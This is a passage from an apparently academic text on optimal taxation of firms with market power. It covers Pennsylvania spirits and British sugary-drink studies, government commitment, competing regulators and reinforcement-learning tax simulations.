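| Mirrlees's problem, *x* = 1.99 | 0.011 | 3.92 | 1.002 at *x* = 1 |
| *M* of a million, tax of 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 | none |
| *M* of 0.1, tax of 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 at a tax of 0.6 |
| Price cap and margin limit, tax of 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 at a tax of 0.6 |

Re-solving the follower's problem finds the errors in the top two rows. The errors in the bottom two rows can be found only by comparing the computed tax with other taxes, because the firm would in fact charge the computed price.

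Testing individual taxes cannot rule out a better one between those tested. Proving that a tax is optimal requires an upper bound on what any tax can achieve, such as the bounds computed by branch and bound. In the small problem with the price cap, revenue is at most 0.12 in one case and 0.18 in the other. A tax of 0.6 raises 0.18, so it is optimal.

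## What estimated models of real markets show

The examples so far took demand and costs as known. In a real market, researchers must estimate both before a computer can search for the best tax. Miravete and colleagues did this for spirits in Pennsylvania, and O'Connell and Smith did it for sugary drinks in Britain. Both studies find that a government loses a lot by ignoring firms' market power. In the Pennsylvania study, the government mispredicts the prices firms will charge, while in the British study it misjudges what society loses when people buy fewer drinks.

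### Spirits in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's state government runs every shop that sells bottled spirits, and the law fixes the shelf price with a formula:

$$p_r = 1.18\,(1.30\,p_w + f).$$

Here *p_w* is the distiller's wholesale price and *f* is a handling fee of $1.05 to $1.55, depending on bottle size. The factor 1.18 adds an 18% liquor tax, which began in 1936 as a temporary levy to rebuild Johnstown after a flood. Together, the 30% markup and the liquor tax amount to an ad valorem tax of 53.4% on the wholesale price.

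Miravete and colleagues obtained every shop's sales from 2002 to 2004, along with wholesale prices. A bottle costs the same everywhere in the state, so differences in purchases between neighbourhoods reflect tastes, not prices. Prices vary over time mainly because distillers run promotions that last four or five weeks. A distiller might time a promotion for a month when demand is already high, which would distort the estimates. The researchers therefore rely on price movements predictable from the same product's price in distant states, such as Idaho and Oregon, and from the prices of sugar and corn. On average, a product loses 3.86% of its sales when its price rises by 1%. If the price of all spirits rises by 1%, total sales fall by 2.8%.

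The distillers' costs do not appear in the data. The researchers infer them by assuming that each observed wholesale price was the distiller's best response and working backwards. One more dollar on the wholesale price adds $1.534 to the shelf price, so for a firm with a single product the pricing condition is

$$p_w - c = \frac{p_r}{1.534\,|\varepsilon|}.$$

The average 750 ml bottle sells for $14.43 and has an elasticity of −3.76. Its wholesale price is then about $8.48 and the distiller's margin about $2.50, which leaves a cost of $5.98. The study's average cost estimate for this size, which accounts for each distiller's whole product range, is $5.99. Across all products, the distillers' margin is about 35% of the money they receive, which is plausible because the seven distillers that published accounts reported gross margins averaging 38%.

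### Cutting the tax with and without foresight

A naive regulator, one that ignores how distillers will respond, would try to maximize revenue by cutting the tax from 53.4% to 30.68%. It would expect shelf prices to fall by 13.4% and revenue to rise by $28.74 million, or 7.75%. In the simulation, however, distillers raise wholesale prices by an average of 3.79%, or 34 cents, so shelf prices fall by only 10.5% and revenue rises by only $3.73 million.

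A small price rise can do this much damage because sales must grow a lot to make up for the lower tax. The study's figures imply that the state's take falls from about $6.16 a bottle to $4.62, so it has to sell a third more bottles to keep its revenue constant. The naive regulator expects sales to rise by 47.5%, but they rise by only 34.6%, slightly more than the increase needed to break even.

In Miravete and colleagues' results, the state's revenue falls $25 million short of its forecast, but the distillers' price rise adds only about $7.6 million to their profits. Most of the shortfall is lost tax on bottles that people would have bought at the lower price. These results do not support the paper's claim that distillers convert 87% of the expected extra revenue into profit.

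A regulator who anticipates the distillers' response cuts the tax only to 39.31%. Revenue then rises by 2.23%, or about $8.3 million, while the distillers gain about $48 million. The next table shows the results under different assumptions about how distillers compete.

| Assumed conduct | Naive tax rate | Revenue gain expected | Revenue gain after distillers respond | Tax rate with foresight | Revenue gain with foresight |
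|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each distiller prices its whole range | 30.68% | 7.75% | 1.01% | 39.31% | 2.23% |
| Each product is priced separately | 30.90% | 7.49% | 1.15% | 39.18% | 2.27% |
| All distillers collude | 29.15% | 9.75% | −1.36% | 42.07% | 1.40% |

If distillers collude, they respond to the naive tax cut by raising wholesale prices by 5.83%, and the state collects less than it did at 53.4%. The first two rows are nearly identical because the big distillers sell many different kinds of spirits, so few of their products compete closely with each other.

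All these tax rates maximise revenue and ignore the harm from drinking. Under the tax cut with foresight, consumers would buy about 12 million more bottles, each with roughly 0.4 litres of pure alcohol. At an external cost of $13 a litre, at the low end of the health estimates the researchers cite in later work, the extra bottles would cause about $63 million of harm, minus the harm avoided from the beer and wine they replaced. The state would gain only $8.3 million. A government that cared about health might well keep the higher tax, though it would also have to weigh the gains to drinkers and distillers.

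Even the advice to a government that wants only revenue is less certain than the table suggests. Pennsylvania did not change its tax during these years, so every effect of a tax change is simulated. The key estimate is the price coefficient, which measures how much a one-dollar price increase deters buyers and is estimated at −0.306. If buyers were 12% less sensitive to price (−0.269), a regulator with foresight would leave the tax at 53.4%, and if they were less sensitive still, it would raise the tax. Without the correction for the timing of promotions, the estimate is −0.267, so whether the state should cut its tax depends on that correction. The researchers argue that much lower price sensitivity is implausible because it would imply negative costs for some products. But the share of such products rises only from 0.74% at −0.30 to 0.80% at −0.26, so this argument does not rule out the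 value at which the advice changes.

### One markup or 312

Miravete, Seim and Thurk (2018), in *One Markup to Rule Them All*, return to the same market with a more detailed model of tastes and data for 2003 and 2004. The best single markup in this model is 24.75%, compared with the actual 30%. Including the 18% liquor tax, the total rate is 47.2%, so the recommended cut is less than half as large as in the earlier study. Revenue rises by only 0.4%. The two studies differ partly because the later one leaves the liquor tax out of revenue.

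The two studies also differ on the shape of demand. The earlier one builds its theory around log-concave demand, but in the later one only 4.3% of products have log-concave demand, and the average curvature is 1.04. Distillers still raise their prices when the tax falls, because a monopolist with the average elasticity would do so at any curvature below about 1.27.

The later study mainly examines what the state loses by applying one markup to every product. Demand for some bottles is much less sensitive to price, so a state that wants revenue can raise more by taxing those bottles more heavily. With a separate markup for each of the 312 products, revenue would rise by 9.8%, or $25.1 million. The markup would average 53% overall and 62% for the smallest bottles. If the state instead maximised consumers' welfare while raising enough money to cover the external costs of alcohol, consumers would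 gain $32 million. A simpler scheme with one markup for each combination of spirit type and bottle size would achieve only a small part of either gain.

The single markup helps buyers of small and cheap bottles, who tend to have lower incomes and less education. It also helps small distillers such as Jacquin, a Philadelphia firm that sells only cheap products, at the expense of Diageo and Bacardi. Miravete and colleagues conclude that the single markup works like a hidden progressive tax.

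That conclusion depends on demand for cheap brands being less elastic, which is partly built into the model. In a logit model, a product's elasticity is roughly its price multiplied by buyers' sensitivity to price, so demand for a cheap bottle comes out less elastic unless its buyers are much more sensitive. The model's average elasticities are −2.81 for cheap brands and −4.74 for expensive ones. In the earlier study, Miravete and colleagues also regressed sales directly on prices to test for stockpiling and found the reverse, with −4.10 for cheap brands and −3.65 for expensive ones. That regression does not correct for the timing of promotions, so it is not conclusive. Both methods show less elastic demand for small bottles than for large ones, so the evidence that the state undertaxes small bottles is stronger than the evidence that it undertaxes cheap brands.

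Since 2016, the law has let the state's liquor board set its own prices for the 150 best-selling spirits to increase its returns. At the time of the study, the board had rarely done so.

### Sugary drinks in Britain

O'Connell and Smith use purchase records from 2008 to 2012. About 30,000 households scanned the groceries they brought home, and about 2,900 people recorded what they bought on the go. Two firms sell almost 60% of the drinks. The model treats drinks makers as setting shelf prices directly, because a 2013 competition inquiry found that makers and supermarkets agree on prices and promotions in yearly plans. Supermarkets run promotions at different times, and O'Connell and Smith use this variation to estimate how shoppers respond to prices.

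When all sugary drinks become 1% dearer, people buy 1.41% less of them. About a third of the lost volume goes to other drinks, such as diet versions and fruit juice. The estimated margins are large for both groups:

| Pounds per litre | Sugary drinks | Other drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Cost | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Margin | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The government maximises the weighted sum described earlier, counting each person's after-tax profits in their utility and subtracting health costs from tax revenue. In the main version, the value of an extra pound to a household is inversely proportional to its income. The researchers put the health cost at about 4 pence for every 10 grams of sugar and assign all of it to the 80% of consumers who get more than a tenth of their calories from added sugar. For those consumers, 10 ounces of sugary drink (about 0.3 litres) does 14 pence of harm.

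The table gives the resulting tax rates. Welfare gains are comparable only between rows with the same objective.

| Objective | Market power | Tax (pence per 10 ounces) | Welfare gain (million pounds a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | counted | 4.19 | 94 |
| Efficiency only | ignored | 11.97 | −71 |
| Efficiency and equality | counted | 5.97 | 167 |
| Efficiency and equality | ignored | 11.26 | 100 |

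If its objective includes equality, a government that ignores market power sets the tax at almost twice the optimal rate, and the welfare gain is 40% smaller than it could be. If the government cares only about efficiency, the excessive tax is worse than no tax. It would save £808 million in health costs and raise £749 million in revenue, but consumers would lose £1,199 million and firms would lose £429 million.

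The margins on untaxed drinks matter almost as much as those on taxed ones. A government that counted the margins on sugary drinks but ignored those on their substitutes would set a tax of roughly zero. The average margin on sugary drinks is about 20 pence per 10 ounces, which is more than the harm, so subtracting this margin from the harm would suggest a subsidy. The correct formula deducts less because it adds back the margins on diet drinks and other substitutes that consumers switch to. It also gives most weight to products whose sales the tax reduces most, and margins per litre are lower on large packs.

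Reducing market power directly would also be worthwhile. In the simulation, making the drinks market perfectly competitive raises welfare by £622 million without any tax, even though people consume more sugar. The best tax in that competitive market is 10.18 pence.

### Who receives the profits

O'Connell and Smith estimate that the government collects 29% of profits through corporate and dividend taxes, 30% goes abroad and 41% goes to British households. The richest 5% of people receive more than 21% of the household share, and the poorest quarter receive less than 3%. These figures come from national accounts and dividend income for the whole economy, because nobody has measured who owns the drinks firms.

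The researchers tested how much this matters by changing only who receives the profits. If the government collected all profits, the best tax would be 3.23 pence, below the efficient rate, because poorer households drink more sugary drinks. If 30% of profits went abroad and the government collected the rest, the best tax would be 4.71 pence, because the government gives no weight to foreign owners. With the actual distribution of profits, it is 5.97 pence. If the government ignored after-tax profits altogether, it would be only a little higher, at 6.90 pence.

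The estimate of harm matters about as much as the treatment of profits. The best tax rises to 8.44 pence if the harm from sugar is 25% larger than assumed, and falls to 3.49 pence if it is 25% smaller. A government that ignored market power in the second case would lose £2 million a year compared with having no tax, instead of gaining £61 million.

### Prices observed after the levy

Britain introduced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in 2018, after the purchase data ended, so O'Connell and Smith could compare their model's predictions with actual prices. They collected prices from six supermarkets' websites for the 12 weeks before the levy and the 18 weeks after. The levy was 24 pence a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml. The prices of these drinks rose by 26 pence a litre, where the model had predicted 28, and the prices of untaxed drinks did not change. Prices also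 rose by about the full tax in Philadelphia and Mexico, but by much less in Berkeley.

The comparison supports the model's account of tastes. When the researchers removed the differences between consumers from the model, predicted pass-through fell to about 50%. The comparison also shows that the British error differs from the one in Pennsylvania. In Britain, a naive regulator would predict shelf prices almost correctly but still choose a bad tax if it ignored the margins.

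However, the observed prices are weak evidence of the size of the margins, because perfectly competitive firms with constant costs would have raised prices by exactly 24 pence, which is also close to what happened. Yet the best tax is 5.97 pence under the estimated margins and 10.18 pence under perfect competition. The evidence for large margins has to come from other sources, such as the firms' accounts, which show gross margins between 35% and 70%.

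### Why assumed conduct matters

Neither study observes costs, so the inferred costs depend on how the researchers think firms compete. The syrup market shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose an analyst knows that buyers take 10 − *p* thousand bottles and that the untaxed price is 6 euros, but does not know the cost. Three assumptions fit these facts equally well:

| Assumed conduct | Inferred cost (euros) | Predicted price with a tax of 2 euros | Best tax if each bottle does 3 euros of harm |
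|---|---|---|---|
| One monopolist | 2 | 7.00 | −2.00 |
| Two Cournot firms | 4 | 7.33 | 1.50 |
| Perfect competition | 6 | 8.00 | 3.00 |

The best policy ranges from a subsidy of 2 euros to a tax of 3 euros, although demand and the observed price are the same in every row. An analyst with good data on prices and sales can estimate demand precisely and still not know which row is right. Observing how prices respond to a real tax would help, because the three predicted responses differ.

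The collusion results for Pennsylvania understate this uncertainty. Miravete and colleagues infer costs by assuming that distillers compete, then use those costs to calculate what the same distillers would charge if they colluded. This shows what would happen if competing distillers formed a cartel. If they were already colluding when the data were collected, the observed prices would include a cartel's margins, and the true costs would be lower than the estimates. Working out what the state should do would then require redoing the whole calculation with the lower costs. The published margins offer some protection against a large error of this kind, but they cover each company's sales in many states and countries.

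### When firms can change the recipe

Both models let firms respond only by changing prices. O'Connell and Smith defend this for drinks on the grounds that the big brands already sell sugary and diet versions, so removing all the sugar from the sugary version would amount to withdrawing it. Under the actual levy, firms changed recipes as well as prices. The comparison with supermarket prices cannot measure the effect of leaving out recipe changes, because the close match is for drinks that still had more than 8 grams of sugar.

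Leaving out a follower's decision can make the computed tax too low. The monopolist in the running example has no production costs and causes an external harm of 0.6 per unit. If its recipe is fixed, the best tax is 0.2, and total surplus less harm is 0.08. Suppose instead that the firm can cut the harm to 0.2 by spending an extra *r* per unit, buyers notice no difference, and the new version is untaxed. The firm then changes the recipe as soon as the tax exceeds *r*.

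If *r* is 0.25, the recommended tax of 0.2 does not change the recipe. A tax just above 0.25 would change it and raise total surplus minus harm to 0.136. This improvement does not appear in the fixed-recipe model, where every increase above 0.2 lowers total surplus minus harm. If *r* is 0.1, the recommended tax does change the recipe. Total surplus minus harm rises to 0.214, but the government collects no revenue instead of the 0.08 it expected.

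The recommended tax is low because it includes a deduction for market power. That deduction makes sense only for the sales that the tax prevents. When firms respond to the tax by improving their recipes, the drinks people still buy become less harmful, which gives no reason for a deduction.

A firm's incentive to cut sugar also depends on the design of the tax. A tax on volume does not reward a firm for using less sugar unless the drink becomes exempt. A levy in bands, like the British one, rewards a cut from 8.5 to 7.5 grams per 100 ml but not a cut from 12 to 9. A tax on the sugar itself rewards every gram removed. O'Connell and Smith find that a sugar tax raises welfare by 23% more than a tax on volume even when recipes stay the same, because it falls most heavily on the sweetest drinks. They also simulate firms that can remove sugar at a cost, and the advantage of the sugar tax grows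 as removing sugar becomes cheaper. This simulation assumes taste does not change. If buyers like the new drink less, their loss has to be subtracted from the welfare gain, and they leave the size of that loss to future work.

### When shoppers can cross the border

Consumers also have a choice that the models leave out, which is to buy the same product where the tax does not apply. Suppose competitive firms sell a product with external harm *h*, and a fraction *b* of the purchases that a tax prevents at home take place across the border instead. Those purchases still harm people at home, so the tax avoids only part of the damage, and the best rate becomes

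$$t = (1-b)\,h.$$

The best tax is 0.4 when the harm is 0.6 and a third of the lost purchases move abroad. The formula assumes the home government gives no weight to foreign shops' profits or foreign tax revenue.

Switching to an untaxed product within the country has a similar effect. O'Connell and Smith calculate that if the sugar in fruit juice and flavoured milk is as harmful as the sugar in soft drinks, the best tax on soft drinks falls from 5.97 to 5.24 pence. The government could solve this problem by taxing juice and milk too, which is easier than extending a tax across a border, and the best rate would then be 6.25 pence.

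Pennsylvania runs seven outlet shops near its borders to discourage residents from buying cheaper spirits in neighbouring states. Miravete and colleagues' model assumes that anyone who stops buying spirits in Pennsylvania buys beer or wine instead. To test whether this assumption matters, they left out the markets with border shops. In a simplified version of the model, the price coefficient moved about 6% closer to zero, which they consider small. This is about half the 12% change at which a revenue-maximising state with foresight would keep its current tax, although the two figures come from different versions of the model.

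The promotions behind the demand estimates may also be a poor guide to cross-border shopping. Few people would change where they shop for a month-long discount on one brand of gin, but more might do so for a permanent tax cut on all spirits. If so, a tax cut would bring back more shoppers and raise more revenue for the state than the model predicts. The additional sales would also do less harm than they appear to, because some of the bottles would replace ones that Pennsylvanians already bought out of state and drank at home.

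## Whether the government can keep to its tax, and what happens when several governments lead

A government leads only if it keeps its tax as announced after firms have reacted. This is easy to assume when a firm reacts by changing the price of a bottle of syrup, which it can change again next week, but harder when the firm reacts by building something it cannot move.

Suppose a plant costs 10 to build and then earns 16 before tax, and the government announces a tax of 25% on those earnings. The firm would pay 4 in tax and keep 12, a profit of 2 after the cost of the plant. But once the plant exists, the firm will run it at any tax below 100%, because the 10 has already been spent. The government could then raise the rate to 90% and collect 14.40. A firm that foresees this does not build, and the government collects nothing. Both could gain if the government could bind itself to a rate below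 37.5%, the rate at which the firm breaks even.

Even a government that cares only about social welfare can have a reason to break its promise on the tax once a plant is built. If the value of public funds is 1.2, every euro that moves from the finished plant to the treasury adds 0.20 to social welfare, and the tax no longer discourages anything. This reason disappears only when the value is exactly 1.

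Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that chooses the best policy anew at every date can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule, because people act on the policies they expect. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Stanley Fischer worked out the case of capital taxes in 1980. In his model, households save first and the government raises money later. A tax on wages would discourage work, but the savings already exist, so even a government that wants only the best for households taxes their savings heavily. Households expect this and save too little.

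### Open-loop and feedback solutions

Dynamic tax games follow a stock over time, such as capital or accumulated pollution. In an **open-loop** solution, the government announces the tax for every future date at the start, and firms take these taxes as given. In a closed-loop or **global** solution, it instead announces a rule that links the tax to the size of the stock. In a **feedback** solution, the government sets only the current tax at each date, without promising anything about future taxes, and firms then respond. The modeller therefore uses backward induction.

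*Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Lü, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives a test for time consistency. The test is to stop the game partway, solve the remainder from the stock reached so far, and check whether the answer matches the rest of the original plan. Open-loop and closed-loop solutions generally fail, while feedback solutions pass by construction. But a feedback solution can leave the government worse off. In the plant example, the government collects up to 6 if it can commit to its tax, whereas nobody builds in the feedback solution.

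The failure comes from the followers' expectations. A firm's decision today depends on the value it places on an extra unit of the stock, called the shadow price, and future taxes affect that value. The government therefore chooses its later taxes partly for their effect on earlier decisions. In *A Stackelberg Model on Taxing Polluting Firms* (Halkos and Papageorgiou, 2008), the government's problem has a multiplier on the firm's shadow price. The multiplier starts at zero because the government has made no promises yet, and moves away from zero as promises accumulate. A government that re-optimises later resets the multiplier to zero, which amounts to ignoring its earlier promises. The open-loop policy is therefore optimal "only when viewed at the initial time" (*Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games*, 2022).

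### When re-optimising changes nothing

A government has no reason to abandon an open-loop plan later if it cannot influence the followers' shadow price. Suppose a household owns capital that returns 10% a year, discounts the future at 4% a year and has logarithmic utility. It consumes 4% of its capital each year whatever taxes it expects, because a higher future tax makes saving less rewarding but also makes the household poorer, and the two effects on consumption cancel. If the household values public services with the same logarithmic function as its own consumption, and the tax pays for them, the best tax on the return is 20% at every date. A government that recalculates the best tax in year ten gets 20% again.

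Earlier authors had inferred inconsistency from the condition that the multiplier must be zero at the start. According to Halkos and Papageorgiou, Danyang Xie showed in 1997 that this condition is not actually required in a model of this type. They stress that such results depend heavily on the game's special structure. With most other utility functions, expected taxes do change saving.

Martín-Herrán and Rubio prove a different condition in *On Coincidence of Feedback and Global Stackelberg Equilibria*. For a class of games with one stock and one decision per firm, the feedback tax equals the rule announced at the start if the tax can bring about the efficient outcome. The government then has no reason to change the rule, because it already gets the outcome it wants. Their comparison does not include announced timetables.

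Their economic example is a model of polluting firms by Hassan Benchekroun and Ngo Van Long (1998). Take the version with one firm, the monopolist of the running example. Each of the *Q* units it sells adds one unit to a pollution stock *S*, of which a fraction δ disappears each year, and the stock does damage of γ*S*²/2 a year. With a discount rate *r*, the government maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\Big[Q-\tfrac12Q^2-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}S^2\Big]dt,\qquad \dot S=Q-\delta S.$$

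For a single firm, the formulas of Martín-Herrán and Rubio reduce to a simple tax per unit:

$$\tau(S)=-1+\frac{2\gamma}{r+2\delta}\,S.$$

The constant is a subsidy of 1, which raises the firm's income from *Q* − *Q*² to 2*Q* − *Q*², twice the total surplus. After discounting, the payments from the part that grows with pollution add up to twice the damage, apart from a constant that the firm cannot influence. The firm's future profit is therefore twice future social welfare plus a constant, at every date and for every level of pollution. The choices that maximize its profit also maximize welfare, so it makes no difference whether the government announces the rule in advance or sets the tax day by day.

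With *r* = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.06, the tax is −1 + 0.48*S*. The firm sells 0.5 while the air is clean and gradually cuts back to 0.2 as pollution rises towards 2. An untaxed firm would keep selling 0.5, and pollution would rise towards 5. The taxed firm cuts back even though it still receives a subsidy of 0.04 per unit when pollution reaches 2, because further pollution would raise its future taxes.

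A timetable, in which the tax depends only on the date, can produce the same sales as the rule with very different taxes. The firm then ignores pollution and sells (1 − *t*)/2, so the government needs a tax that rises from 0 towards 0.6. The government would also keep to this timetable if it re-optimised later, because the firm's sales depend only on the current tax. But the timetable would set the wrong tax if pollution departed from the forecast, whereas the rule would adjust.

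The timetable raises money and the rule costs money, but this does not affect welfare here, which is total surplus minus damage. It would matter to a government with a value of public funds above 1. An efficient tax does not give such a government everything it wants, so the proof does not apply. The government in the plant example is in this position because it wants both the plant and the plant's earnings. Martín-Herrán and Rubio also found a misprint in the constant term of the original rule for several firms, which Benchekroun and Long confirmed.

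### Making the promise credible

Parliament can write the 25% rate into law, or the state can sign a contract with the firm. Either works if breaking it would cost the government at least 12, the most it could gain by taking all the plant's earnings. Either therefore depends on courts that would award compensation, or opponents who could block a repeal. But both also make it harder to change the tax for a good reason, such as new evidence of harm.

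Reputation can do the job without a law if the situation repeats. Suppose a firm considers building a new plant every year, each plant lasts one year, and no firm ever builds again after a broken promise. The government can collect 16 once or 4 every year. If it values a euro next year at β euros today, keeping its word pays when

$$\frac{4}{1-\beta}\ge 16,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta\ge 0.75.$$

At a tax of 35%, the government collects 5.60 a year and the threshold falls to 0.65. Firms can therefore trust some governments to keep to a high tax but not to a low one. A government with a 30% chance of losing office each year, and no interest in what happens afterwards, has a β of at most 0.7. Firms would build if it promised a tax of 35%, but not if it promised 25%. This assumes that nobody knows of a final year. If they did, the government would seize the last plant's earnings, so nobody would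 build that plant, and the government would then have nothing to lose by seizing earnings the year before.

A third remedy is a compulsory delay before any tax increase. Suppose the plant earns 4 a year for four years, interest is zero, and an increase takes effect three years after its announcement. The firm expects the government to announce a 100% tax on the day the plant opens. At an initial rate of 25%, the firm keeps 9 over the first three years, which is less than the plant's cost of 10. At an initial rate of one sixth, it keeps 10 and breaks even. The government then collects 2 in the first three years and 4 in the last, for a total of 6, the same as it could get with full commitment. If the delay is shorter than two and a half years, the firm loses money even at an initial rate of zero. The delay must therefore cover most of the time the firm needs to recover its money, and the government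 must be unable to abolish it.

### When several governments lead

Governments that trade with each other also have to anticipate each other's taxes. In the energy-trade model of *When Nash Meets Stackelberg*, each government sets taxes on its own Cournot electricity producers and chooses how much electricity to import and export. A common price balances imports with exports. Each government minimises the cost of emissions plus spending on imports minus income from exports. In some versions it also counts tax revenue. Consumers enter the model only through a cap on the domestic price.

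Such a game may have no equilibrium unless the governments randomise, even if each has a best tax against any given taxes abroad. In the paper's example, the followers' conditions leave each of two leaders only two options, which can be called a high and a low tax. One government gains 1 if the taxes match, and the other gains 1 if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each government choosing its tax by tossing a coin.

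If each leader has one follower with a linear problem and everyone's choices are bounded, a mixed equilibrium exists, meaning one in which players may randomise. Without the bounds, a mixed equilibrium may not exist. Deciding whether there is an equilibrium without randomising is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete.

The algorithm for finding a mixed equilibrium has four steps:

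1. Replace each country's producers with their KKT conditions. The complementarity constraints split the government's options into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, often with gaps between them.
2. Fill the gaps by adding every weighted average of the options.
3. Solve the game with the enlarged sets of options, which are convex.
4. If a government's solution lies in a gap, write it as a weighted average of real options and use the weights as probabilities.

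In the example, the second step allows any tax between low and high, the third finds the midpoint for both governments, and the fourth replaces that midpoint with a coin toss between low and high. This replacement is valid because each government's objective is linear in its own choices, so its average payoff from the low and high taxes equals its payoff from the midpoint.

Listing all the pieces takes a long time. A faster version starts with a few, solves the game, and adds a piece whenever a government could gain by moving to it. On 50 difficult cases with seven countries and a limit of 30 minutes, the method using the full list solved 20 and the best faster version solved 47. Real governments do not choose taxes at random, but the researchers could settle only 10 cases when they ruled out randomising.

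They also simulated 50 pairs of countries. Allowing trade never raised total emissions and lowered them by 35.9% on average, because clean power from one country replaced dirty power in the other. When governments counted carbon-tax revenue as income, total emissions were higher in 40 of the 50 cases, by 13.5% on average. A tax that closes a coal plant raises no money from it, so these governments set lower taxes.

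The finding on revenue is less certain. Governments in the comparison group give no weight to profits or consumer surplus, so little besides the price cap limits their taxes. For the other governments, the program replaces revenue (tax times output) with linear bounds. When tax and output are each half their maximum, these bounds allow a figure twice the true revenue.

Leaving out consumers also matters in the paper's case study of Chile and Argentina, which uses data from 2018 and 2019. When the two countries trade power, Chile raises its carbon tax and imports, while Argentina lowers its tax so that its gas plants can export. Argentine consumers pay more for power and use less, but their government's objective includes this loss only if the price reaches the cap.

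### Competing climate regulators

Rivalry between governments can push taxes in either direction. Suppose two countries have one firm each, both firms sell in the market of the running example, and half the buyers live in each country. Each unit causes harm of 0.6, which the countries share equally. A single regulator would set a tax of 0.4. If both countries tax every unit, each chooses 0.38, and the total rises to 0.76 because each government keeps all the revenue from its own tax while foreigners bear much of the burden. Total surplus less harm is then 0.051, compared with 0.08 under the single regulator and 0.044 without a tax.

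Suppose each country has a separate market with its own monopolist, and only the harm crosses the border. Each government counts only half the harm, so it subsidises its monopolist by 0.4, whereas a single regulator would tax it by 0.2.

Adler, Andreana and de Jong (2026), in *Competing firms, competing regulators*, model airline routes within North America, within Western Europe and across the Atlantic. Regulators set a charge per ton of carbon dioxide on flights that leave their airports, and airlines then choose fares, flight frequencies and aircraft. Each regional regulator takes into account the effects on its own passengers and airlines, its own revenue, and half the climate damage. The study values the damage at 200 euros per ton of carbon dioxide and triples that figure to allow for aviation's other warming effects.

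| Who sets the charges | Charge in Europe (euros a ton) | Charge in North America (euros a ton) | Welfare gain over no charges (billion euros a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing regulators | 51 | 29 | 11.21 |
| One regulator, one rate | 60 | 60 | 13.74 |
| One regulator, two rates | 51 | 60 | 13.98 |
| Regional and global regulators together | 53 | 43 | 13.20 |

Fragmented regulation therefore costs 2.5 to 2.8 billion euros a year, about a fifth of what a single regulator could achieve. Nearly all of this loss comes from the low North American charge, and tailoring the rate to each region adds only 0.24 billion. In the last row, a global regulator charges 53 euros, Europe adds nothing, and North America returns 10 euros as a subsidy.

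In Adler and colleagues' results, neither regional charge exceeds the single regulator's. This contradicts their statement that the results confirm their theoretical finding that competing regulators tax too much. The reason is probably domestic routes, where a region's own passengers and airlines bear the charge while half the climate benefit goes elsewhere.

All the charges are far below the damage, mainly because airlines with market power already restrict flights. The model probably exaggerates this effect. Its average fare for short-haul business travel on the large American network airlines is 3,001 euros, while the actual average is 814 euros. If the model's margins are also too high, its charges are too low.

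A single regulator would also need North America's consent. If it set two rates, North America would lose 4.76 billion euros a year compared with no charges, whereas it gains 3.08 billion when the regulators compete. Europe would have to pay North America between 7.84 and 10.63 billion a year to make both regions at least as well off as under competition. Much of this payment results from the assumption that the single regulator splits its revenue equally between the regions. The study's figures imply that flights from North American airports would raise roughly 21 billion of the 30 billion in revenue, so if each region kept its own revenue, a payment of about 1.5 billion could be enough.

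Which region has to pay the other depends on the estimate of climate damage. If the damage is valued at 30% of the original estimate, a single regulator would subsidise flights by 72 to 81 euros a ton to offset market power, and fragmentation would still cost about 2.4 billion a year. But North America would then have to pay Europe between 8.45 and 10.82 billion a year with two rates. An agreement to make fixed payments could therefore lose one region's support when the damage estimate changes, and it also relies on a government keeping its promise to pay each year.

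## Finding taxes by simulation and machine learning

The methods described so far need equations for the followers' best responses, or at least a program that can solve for them. In a model with a hundred different workers, ten firms that set prices and wages, and taxes that change every quarter, neither may be available. Some researchers therefore have simulated players learn their responses through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that earn the highest rewards.

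### Learning a best response by practice

A program can learn to play the monopolist in the running example using only a simulator that returns its profit. In each round it is given a tax *t*, sets a price *p* and receives (*p* − *t*)(1 − *p*). It then becomes slightly more likely to choose prices that earned more than usual. After enough rounds with many different taxes, it charges close to (1 + *t*)/2 without being given that formula. A second program, playing the government, tries different taxes, observes the revenue after the firm has responded, and settles near a tax of one half. In larger models, each program is usually a neural network that turns what a player observes into probabilities for each possible action.

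*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes such a learned tax planner as a Stackelberg problem solved by nested reinforcement learning. In its road network example, drivers who each learn their own best route can end up with costs a third higher than under a central planner. Closing that gap requires a tax, in this case a road toll, rather than a better learning algorithm.

Learned responses are only approximate. Without a tax, charging 0.55 instead of 0.50 lowers the monopolist's profit by just 1%, so a program that learns from noisy rewards can hardly distinguish the two prices, even though sales are 10% lower at the higher price.

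### Why training everyone at once is unstable

Suppose the firm and the government learn at the same time, and each improves its choice as if the other's current choice were fixed. The government then repeats the naive regulator's mistake at every step. With no tax, the firm charges 0.5. At that price a higher tax would bring in more money, so the government raises the tax. The firm responds by raising its price, and the government raises the tax again because a higher tax would still bring in more at the new price. The tax and the price both climb towards 1, where nobody buys and the government collects nothing instead of the 0.125 it could have collected.

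Random exploration makes this worse. Early in training the players choose almost at random, and an extreme tax or wage can wipe out another player's gains whatever that player does. A monopolist that charges well above 1 sells nothing, even after a small price cut, so it can't learn from its rewards to charge less. In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) found that training all players without preparation often ended in an economy with almost no activity.

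One remedy is to let the followers learn faster than the government, so that the government can judge each tax by their response to it. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how long this takes in a simulation where language models play the workers and the government. The government could change its taxes only at the start of a tax year. It reached 62% of the highest attainable welfare with 8 steps in a year, 85% with 64 and 90% with 128. Increasing the year to 256 steps brought no further gain. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a tax change.

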